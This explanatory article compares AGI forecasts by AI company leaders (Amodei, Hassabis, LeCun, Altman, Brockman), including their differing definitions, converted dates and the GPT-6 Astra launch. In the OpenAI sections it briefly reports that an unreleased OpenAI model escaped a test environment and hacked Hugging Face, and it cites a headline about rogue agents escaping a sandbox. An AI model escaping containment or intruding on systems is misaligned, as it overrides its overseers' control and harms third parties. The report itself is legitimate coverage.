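# Disagreement among AI company leaders about when AGI arrives

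## What the leaders are disagreeing about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several frontier companies, which train the most capable models, are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their founders, executives and research heads have often said publicly when they expect AGI, and their answers have differed by as much as ten years. By late 2026, one leader was speaking of AGI as having already arrived, while another still maintained that the industry's main technology would never produce it.

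### Three answers at Davos

Three of these answers came from the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to do Nobel-level scientific research in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, shared a stage with Amodei and put AGI five to ten years away. Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta to start his own company, said at a separate event that large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. A large language model is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict text, then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. All the leading AI products use such models.

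The World Economic Forum's transcript of the joint session quotes Amodei and Hassabis at greater length, though it was produced by speech-recognition software and may contain errors. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded Amodei of a forecast he had made in Paris the year before, that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do any human task and would perform as well as a Nobel prizewinner in many fields. Amodei replied that the forecast would not prove far off. Later in the session he said that AI might be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that."

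Amodei's reasoning rests on a feedback loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation of models, which arrives sooner and helps more. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most of a software engineer's job from end to end. He granted that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, because making chips and training models take time. He thought the process could take a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

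Hassabis agreed that progress would come first in coding and mathematics, where it is easy to check whether the output is right. Natural science is slower because a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. He also thought that one or two ingredients might still be missing, above all the ability to come up with new questions or theories rather than solve problems posed by others. He said it was unknown whether the loop could be fully closed, and suggested that in some domains it may take AGI to close it. Amodei sees the loop as the way the industry gets to AI that outdoes people at everything, whereas Hassabis allowed that such AI might have to come first. Amodei attributed their disagreement over dates to how fast AI closes the loop on coding. He added that he would prefer Hassabis's timeline, and that Hassabis might be right.

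LeCun's "never" applied only to language models. He told his audience that training them, or training on text alone, would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that the next revolution would come from world models. A world model is a system's internal model of how the world changes, which it uses to predict the results of actions. In a May 2025 interview, he had also ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up" language models, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He objects that such models handle language well but the physical world badly. He gave no date for human-level AI in either statement.

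The three answers are hard to compare because a forecast of AGI has four parts, and each man filled in different ones.

| | What is to arrive | By when | With what probability | By what technical route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI better than humans at everything | One to two years, maybe a little longer | Not stated | Models that write code and do AI research, and so speed up their successors |
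| Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive capabilities | The end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" | 50% for the end of the decade | Present methods plus perhaps one or two breakthroughs |
| LeCun | Human-level intelligence | Not stated | None at all for language models | World models that learn from video and other data about the physical world |

The leaders disagree about how human-level AI will arrive, as well as when. LeCun could in principle expect it sooner than Hassabis does and still reject the way Amodei thinks it will come. The "by when" column shows only that Amodei and Hassabis expect different dates and that LeCun refuses to give one.

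### The people and their posts

Several people in this debate changed jobs around the time they were making forecasts, though Amodei still runs Anthropic, which he co-founded after working at OpenAI. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on predicting protein structures, led Google DeepMind until August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) then announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind as senior vice president. The press disagreed about what the move meant. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked it to model delays and high-profile departures, while the headline of the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* described Hassabis as "elevated". His forecasts also changed, and in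 the second half of 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist and left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds world models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts the company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion. He also has an academic post, and the slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026), *World Models*, list both New York University and AMI Labs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told the audience language models are not the future of AI.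 He repeated the point in Paris in July. LeCun, often introduced as the academic sceptic, is also a founder whose investors are betting that the rest of the industry has picked the wrong technology.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend Davos that year, but Kahn counted him among the most confident because he had said that the world was already beginning to slip past AGI towards something greater. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, went further on 3 September 2026, when the company released its GPT-6 Astra model. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that company executives thought the release could mark the moment when AI equalled human capabilities.

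### What is supposed to arrive

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system could meet this economic test without producing a great scientific idea, provided it did most paid work better than people do. The charter does not specify which tasks count or how to measure "most". This vagueness mattered legally while OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft tied rights and payments to the arrival of AGI.

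OpenAI's leaders have not always held to this wording. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated in April that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but he did not define the term. Brockman was less precise still in September. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the press briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That is a harsh reading, but Brockman did give a date for AGI without a test for whether it has arrived, and nobody can check his claim against the charter until someone counts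 the tasks.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is better than Nobel-level experts in most fields and can work alone on long tasks. This sets a much higher intellectual bar than the charter's definition, since most paid work does not require a Nobel laureate, but it does not require that the economy has already changed. Amodei told the Davos audience that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, then said this seemed inconsistent with AI overtaking people in one or two. He attributed the difference to the time companies take to replace workers and to workers moving to other jobs.

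Hassabis has set a still more demanding standard. In a second talk at Davos, which Kahn also covered, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He said the system should be able to propose a conjecture worth solving as well as solve a hard one. In the joint session, he also counted working robots as part of AGI. An AI that did most office work better than people but never produced an original theory could therefore satisfy OpenAI's charter and fail Hassabis's definition. The two companies could then give different dates for AGI even if they agreed on all the facts.

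LeCun usually says "human-level AI" and objects to the word "general". In a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that survival required, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history but loses easily to an ordinary computer program that is not especially difficult to write. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only by human standards.

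Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, had already replied to this argument in 2025. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. In their view, the human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both positions can be true, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn without those limits. The exchange also has little bearing on predicted dates, because LeCun measures AI against human ability when he speaks of human-level AI, whether or not that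 ability is general.

The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. Progress would be measured by how fast a system learns new tasks. The paper criticizes the charter's definition because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks to apply it. It also calls an earlier definition by Hassabis inconsistent because that definition claims generality but covers only what humans can do. If speed of learning is the measure, passing many exams and writing many programs counts for less than it does under the charter, so the same model can look close to the goal under one definition and far from it under the other.

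Superintelligence is more advanced than all of these. The word usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly everything, though Kahn, explaining Altman's use of it, defines it as AI smarter than all humans combined. Altman's April principles mention both superintelligence and AGI without defining either.

Speakers who share a definition of AGI may still have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Wording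 alone can change an estimate by decades. In a large survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Still, the report concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

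### Turning phrases into dates

Leaders tend to say how many years away AGI is ("two years") rather than give a date, and working out the date is harder than it looks. Amodei's "one to two years", counted from January 2026, means January 2027 to January 2028, or somewhat later because he allowed for "a little longer". This fits his earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027, which ends in December 2027.

Hassabis's forecast is less clear. Minton Beddoes recalled that in 2025 Hassabis had given a 50% chance of AGI "by the end of the decade", and he answered that he was still on the same kind of timeline. If the decade is the 2020s, that means even odds by about the end of 2030. Kahn's report gives the 50% chance as "within the decade", which could also mean within ten years, or by January 2036. In the same session, Hassabis spoke of "five to 10 years", which gives January 2031 to January 2036. Taken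 literally, that range conflicts with even odds by the end of 2030, because it starts after that date. He was most likely rounding. The gap between the end of Amodei's range, January 2028, and Hassabis's forecast is just under three years if Hassabis meant the end of 2030, and eight years if he meant January 2036.

News reports can also leave out a speaker's hedges. Kahn wrote that Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year, but in the joint session, at least, Amodei said that models "might" be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of that work.

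Forecasters try to avoid these problems by giving a median date, the date by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045, with the remaining 20% for later or never. Her median is the end of 2032, which means she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never.

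A forecaster whose median estimate for AGI is 2032 can truthfully say it could come "as early as 2027". So can one whose median is 2060, as long as he gives 2027 some small chance. The phrase marks the early end of the range a speaker thinks possible and doesn't indicate the median. A headline that changed it to "expects AGI in 2027" would misstate the first forecaster's median by five years and the second's by 33.

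Hassabis's 50% is the only Davos statement that converts directly into a median, once the listener has settled which decade he meant. Amodei attached no probability to his range. At one point he asked the audience to assume that he was right and that it "can be done in one to two years", which is closer to a claim about what is possible than to a median. LeCun's position implies that language models have no median date, because the probability that they reach human level never gets to 50%. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. It suggested as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which amounts to a median date less than two years away.

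People often describe the whole dispute as one between AI company executives and independent forecasters, academics and analysts. In this account, the executives, who build and sell the systems, expect AGI within a few years, while the independents, who have nothing to sell, expect a longer wait or doubt that the present approach will work.

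## Forecasts by the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI

The public knows the executives' views mostly from essays, podcasts, press briefings and letters to governments. These statements are good evidence of what an executive was willing to say publicly at the time. They are much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because they seldom include a probability and nobody knows how well calibrated the executive's probabilities would be. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Testing this requires dozens of her forecasts that have come due, each with a probability and a clear test, and the arrival of AGI can't provide that record by itself because it will happen at most once.

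Company leaders also have some control over what they are forecasting. Altman, for example, can speed up or delay OpenAI's next training run and has a large say in what the company calls the result, so his forecasts are partly statements of intent.

### Anthropic's dates

Amodei gave his best-known date in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He asked readers to assume it would come fairly soon, and devoted most of the essay to what it might do for medicine, poverty and government in the five to ten years afterwards.

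In early 2025, Dario Amodei kept roughly the same date but qualified it differently. In a January essay on American export controls, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". In a February statement on the AI summit in Paris, he expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". A year later, the moderator at Davos put the Paris forecast to him but left out "possibly" and the 2030 date.

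Anthropic then made the forecast a company position. In March 2025 it sent recommendations for a national AI plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. "We expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027," the company wrote when it announced the submission, citing Amodei's essay as the source. Amodei had been more cautious in the essay, writing that powerful AI "could" come in 2026. In the submission, Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a large expansion of electricity supply, and both requests look more urgent if the date is near.

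The submission was more useful than most such statements in one respect, because Anthropic listed the capabilities it expected and people could test a model against them. Besides matching Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines, a powerful AI system would be able to use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and to reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks. It would also be able to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. People could still argue about what "most disciplines" means.

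In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of powerful AI, that such AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", although it could also be considerably further out. This matches what he said at Davos the same month. In the ten months since the White House submission, the far end of the window had moved by about the same amount, from early 2027 to January 2028, which forecasters call slippage. However, the hedges in the two documents differ enough that Amodei could fairly say he had never committed to the earlier date.

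Amodei came closest to giving a real probability in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He put about 90% on getting a country of geniuses in a datacenter within ten years. He described one to three years as a hunch, closer to fifty-fifty. Taken literally, these figures put his median date as late as early 2029, about two years after the window that Anthropic had given the White House. They also leave about 40% for the following seven years and 10% for later or never. His main long-run doubt was about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel.

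Amodei is less certain than someone who read only the headlines would think. He has said "as early as", "most likely", "possibly" and "fifty-fifty" about overlapping periods, and these phrases imply quite different probabilities.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

By September 2026, Amodei was proposing a slower pace for AI as well as forecasting its progress. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes his long essay setting out a plan to slow the development of advanced AI. Altman and Musk also called for a slower pace that month, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity.

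Amodei's plan begins with steps a company can take alone. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The later steps need governments. Amodei hoped the leading companies could agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. He also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and the hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves without human help.

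As ABC News reports them, none of these proposals includes an arrival date. Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. His support for a speed limit suggests that he doesn't think self-improving AI is decades away, since if he did, he would have little reason to negotiate its speed now.

The plan also makes Amodei's forecasts harder to judge. If governments and companies adopted it and powerful AI arrived in 2030, his dates would look wrong even if he had been right about what was technically possible. He does not usually say whether his published dates assume a slowdown. But a binding slowdown seemed unlikely that autumn. US President Donald Trump opposed the idea, companies were competing with one another and with China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for very large share offerings,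 although OpenAI had said it would not go public that year while it worked on safety.

### OpenAI's dates

In *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay of September 2024, Altman wrote that the world might have superintelligence "in a few thousand days", and that it might take longer. Two thousand days after the essay falls in March 2030, and three thousand in December 2032. Some later accounts have misdated the phrase. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) attributed it to a blog post that Altman had published that month, alongside a different claim, that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The wrong date shifts the forecast by only three or four months. Pairing the two statements is more misleading, because only the first is about timing. The second is about how to build AGI, which OpenAI could know years before AGI is built.

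Altman had already started to play down the importance of AGI's arrival. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasted this with OpenAI's statement nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". If AGI means something more modest than it used to, it will arrive sooner and change less.

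In an interview with Bloomberg the next month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, which run from chatbots through systems that reason, act and invent to systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. He said each level would meet some people's definition of AGI. He also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably be developed during the coming presidential term, which ends in January 2029. "Probably" means more than 50%, so his median was January 2029 or earlier. This forecast is clearer than most he has given since.

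By the summer of 2025, Sam Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI had earlier been more enthusiastic about it. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the company's head of sales had named her team the "AGI Sherpas", and that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had led researchers in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!" In September, Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that some of his rivals expected it sooner. Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor, said in October that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. Windows Central reported that in December, on the Big Technology Podcast, Altman suggested that AGI had never been properly defined and might already have "whooshed by".

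Sam Altman's statements about how close AGI is varied in 2026. In April he discussed the promise in OpenAI's charter about rivals close to AGI and explained why he thought "we're not there yet", according to the interview summary in The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026). He told *Forbes*, for a profile quoted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. He said AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one.

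In two podcasts that summer, Altman moved his forecast closer again. On one, according to 龙's Chinese account, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he judged that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's current model, was approaching the threshold. On the other, summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he said that humanity had already entered the singularity, the period in which AI advances speed up further advances. He described it as a steep, continuous curve with no single turning point and, if he is right, any date for AGI is arbitrary.

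In late August, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to *TIME* for Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Altman told the magazine that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that it would call AGI by the end of 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reported. He also expected Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and called this "a very AGI-like thing". Both remarks are carefully worded. Outsiders could not examine an internal system, and OpenAI would decide what to call AGI.

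In the same period, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated that the company was "80% of the way" to AGI, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). Unlike Altman's forecast, this estimate doesn't give a date, and it can't be converted into one without knowing how fast the remaining 20% will go. If OpenAI had covered 80% of the distance at a constant pace since its founding in December 2015, it would cover the rest by about the spring of 2029. If most of the progress came in the last two years, the rest might take a few months. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an analysis on a Chinese technology news site, objects that nobody outside OpenAI can check what the 80% is a percentage of.

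Altman's predicted date for AGI has moved earlier. In January 2025 he thought AGI would probably come within four years, and in August 2026 he expected it within about four months. Amodei's expected wait stayed at one to two years through 2025. The change in Altman's forecast could mean that OpenAI's leaders saw progress that surprised them, or that they lowered their standard for what counts as AGI. It is hard to tell which from his public statements, because he began to describe AGI as less important at the same time as he moved its date earlier.

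*How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises a book about the industry's leaders by the journalist Kevin Roose. Roose reports that many of Altman's former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. Some of them left on bad terms, but their complaint is another good reason not to treat one interview as his settled view, especially when he has withdrawn a claim within days.

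### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 Brockman went further than Altman had. At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra he told reporters, "I think we're there," and said he would leave readers to decide whether the model qualified. Fried reported that Brockman was giving a personal belief. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took the quotation from the *Washington Post* and gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, a looser standard than the one in the company's charter.

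His other remarks at the briefing were less direct. He said that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, the answer would be "about this time", and it might be about this model. He had been vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. According to 卜's Chinese report on that interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, Brockman thought that most people's threshold for AGI would fall among the previous model, Astra and the next one, and that in a certain sense the AGI era had already begun.

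These are three separate claims. The first, "We're there", is about the present. The second is a guess about what historians will think, so nobody can show it to be wrong until historians have formed a view. In the third, from the interview, he spread AGI's arrival over three models and left "most people" to decide what counts as AGI. Headline writers mostly used the first claim.

Earlier in the same interview, Brockman had praised how Alan Turing dealt with this kind of problem. Turing thought "intelligent" was too vague a word to argue about, so in 1950 he proposed a test that a machine passes if a person can't tell its conversation from a human's. Brockman did not offer a similar test for AGI at the briefing.

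He did offer evidence that Astra is very capable. He stressed that it can control a person's computer, filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and moving around websites, often faster than a human could. OpenAI showed it formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it handled other errands. The company also said that Astra could lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and help improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. This is a wider range of work than most people manage. But OpenAI chose the tasks, and Fried cautioned that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do such work in the real world without serious errors. For a fair test against the charter, someone with no stake in the result would need to choose tasks from across the economy.

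Brockman also announced that Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Astra's score depends heavily on the setup. According to 钛媒体, OpenAI reported 99.9%, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, published 62.7% for Astra in a neutral setup. OpenAI used its own setup, which let the model keep a memory of its earlier reasoning. The higher figure is legitimate, since customers will also use Astra with supporting software, but it measures the model and software together.

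Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reported that the foundation called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine that the test covers only one part of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but such failures would count against Astra under Hassabis's definition and not under the charter's.

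Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also objected to OpenAI's looser definition. She asked which humans a system must be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. She argued that nobody can judge from the public evidence whether AGI has arrived, because there is no stable measure. This objection is stronger than Walsh's because it applies both to people who say AGI has arrived and to those who deny it. By contrast, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and one of OpenAI's main partners, wrote that AGI "has arrived" with Astra.

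### What Altman said two days earlier

Altman's view that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term" circulated widely after the launch, but he had expressed it before Brockman spoke to reporters. He made the remark on the Sources podcast, and Sources' *Trailer* had announced the full conversation for Tuesday 1 September, two days before Brockman's comments. 钛媒体 reversed the order, presenting the remark as the chief executive tempering his president's celebration.

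Information Age quotes Altman calling AGI "very poorly defined", but also allowing that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He said many people would look at current models and conclude that AGI had arrived. He also said that declaring AGI would have no significance, and that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Altman and Brockman therefore had similar views of what the models could do, but differed on whether to call it AGI.

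Walsh agreed with Altman about the term but thought it still mattered to OpenAI, which in his view needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI does have this financial interest, and it may have influenced Brockman's statements. It explains Altman's less well, because a chief executive who wanted only to promote AGI to investors would be unlikely to call it irrelevant on a public podcast.

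According to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, Altman explained on the podcast why OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major training run after one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On the day of the launch, he told Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Two weeks later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. If he acts on this, OpenAI's dates could slip for reasons unrelated to what its models can learn.

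### Why both companies expect it soon

Leaders at both companies give two main reasons. One is that AI has improved steadily as developers have used more computing power, which they expect to continue. Amodei and several of his co-founders helped document this pattern in a 2020 paper on language models, while they worked at OpenAI. They found that a model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is the computing power used in training, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cited them as the main reason to expect powerful AI soon, and argued that the models' abilities had risen smoothly while the public swung between excitement and disappointment.

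Altman put the same idea more loosely in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the step before, so a company that wants steady progress must keep multiplying its spending or find cheaper methods. OpenAI has acted as if it believes this. It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to iPhone in Canada, and trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, its largest training run to that point.

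A scaling law, however, does not give a date for AGI. It predicts how well a model will guess the next piece of text, and forecasters must still judge how good those guesses must be before the model can do a chemist's job. Amodei and Altman do this by extrapolating from the skills that models have gained so far. This approach has worked well enough to prove many sceptics wrong, but its forecasts do not follow from the scaling law.

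The other reason is the feedback loop that Amodei described at Davos, which explains why the dates are so near. Steady progress alone might take a decade to reach Nobel-level work. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that the company might be one to two years away from models that could build the next generation by themselves. He gives the same period for powerful AI, so his forecast depends heavily on models reaching that point on time.

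OpenAI has described an early version of the loop and set target dates for automating its research. Fried reported that earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training of Astra, a first for OpenAI. Siegler, who thought Brockman's announcement flippant, argued that this detail could matter far more than any declaration of AGI if such work keeps accelerating. But supervising part of a training run is a long way from designing and carrying out all of it, and OpenAI did not tell reporters how much time the models had saved.

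### A capability to come and a threshold already passed

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI share much of their reasoning but forecast different things. Anthropic's leaders describe a set of abilities and estimate when a model will have them. OpenAI's leaders have increasingly treated AGI as a gradual process that is already under way, which lets Brockman say that AGI has arrived and Altman say that the moment of arrival doesn't matter.

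Altman and Amodei sometimes describe AI in similar terms. A few days after the launch, Altman said that, with Astra, anyone who wants a company "now has genius-level employees in every area of expertise". Taken literally, this would meet much of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, ahead of his schedule. Altman's examples were more modest. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* describes one person who used an earlier model to write software that he sold to 50 customers for about $500 a month, and another who made a computer game that Altman suspected only OpenAI's staff would find funny. The change is real, because software for so few people would not have repaid an engineer's salary before, but these examples fall short of the Nobel-level AI in a datacenter that Amodei describes.

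The forecasts also differ in how far anyone could prove them wrong.

| Forecast | What would have to exist | By when | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at Nobel level in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks | Early 2027 | Outside experts with access to the models |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Much the same, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Even odds by about early 2029 | Outside experts, though a miss would not refute a forecast of 50% |
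| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | End of 2026 | OpenAI |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Broad agreement, in hindsight, that AGI dates from about the time of Astra | A couple of years later | Nobody before then |

Anthropic made the riskiest forecast in March 2025, when it named both a demanding set of abilities and a narrow window for them. OpenAI's year-end forecast has the earliest firm deadline, but the company could meet it just by announcing that it has AGI. 钛媒体 proposes a better test, which is whether OpenAI can point by the end of 2026 to an internal system that clearly outperforms people on a broad, independently sampled set of economically valuable tasks. That would hold Altman to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter instead of to whatever the company is then willing to call AGI.

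## How Google DeepMind's estimates shortened

Demis Hassabis's forecasts moved closer in 2026, but he kept the same standard for AGI, whereas Altman's standard loosened as his forecasts moved closer. "My definition of AGI has never changed," Hassabis said in February at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In April and July, he described AGI in much the same words, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His dates are unusually useful as evidence because he did not bring them forward by making his definition easier to meet.

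### What he said, and when

Hassabis has said for years that AGI is fairly close. In May 2023, Bove reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* that Hassabis thought human-level AI might be only a few years away. It is hard to infer his median date from that wording.

Hassabis was more precise in 2025. In *WIRED*'s series The Big Interview, he gave "maybe 50% chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance was 50% by 2030, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He still used both estimates in January 2026, when he spoke at Davos of five to ten years and also stood by a 50% chance by the end of the decade. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, reporting on another interview, summarised his view as five to ten years "at the earliest", which would put AGI later than his other estimates do.

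In April 2026 Hassabis told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI arriving "within the next 5 years", according to a transcript by Versolexis. When Stebbings asked whether that was closer than he had once thought, Hassabis replied, "Not really." When he and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010, they had projected how computing power would grow and algorithms would improve, and estimated that AGI would take about 20 years. He thought they were "pretty much on track".

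In May, Hassabis said at Google's developer conference that he expected AGI "around 2030, plus or minus a year", as PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported, and he told Axios that 2029 was now possible. He repeated the estimate that week at Stanford's business school. McDowell (2026) published the Stanford transcript on 18 June, so some later accounts date the estimate to June. The transcription software rendered the year as "20, 30", but Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes it correctly.

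Accounts of his October interview give this earlier estimate as "three to five years", which is a fair conversion because 2029 and 2031 are three and five years after 2026. The Paper, a Chinese news site, reported three to five years with a further margin of a year, which counts the same uncertainty twice.

Hassabis was vaguer over the summer. In a July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". When he stepped down as chief executive in August, he called it "close at hand", according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). In October he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

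| When he spoke | Estimate | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50% by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years; also 50% by the end of the decade | January 2031 to January 2036; also even odds by about the end of 2030 |
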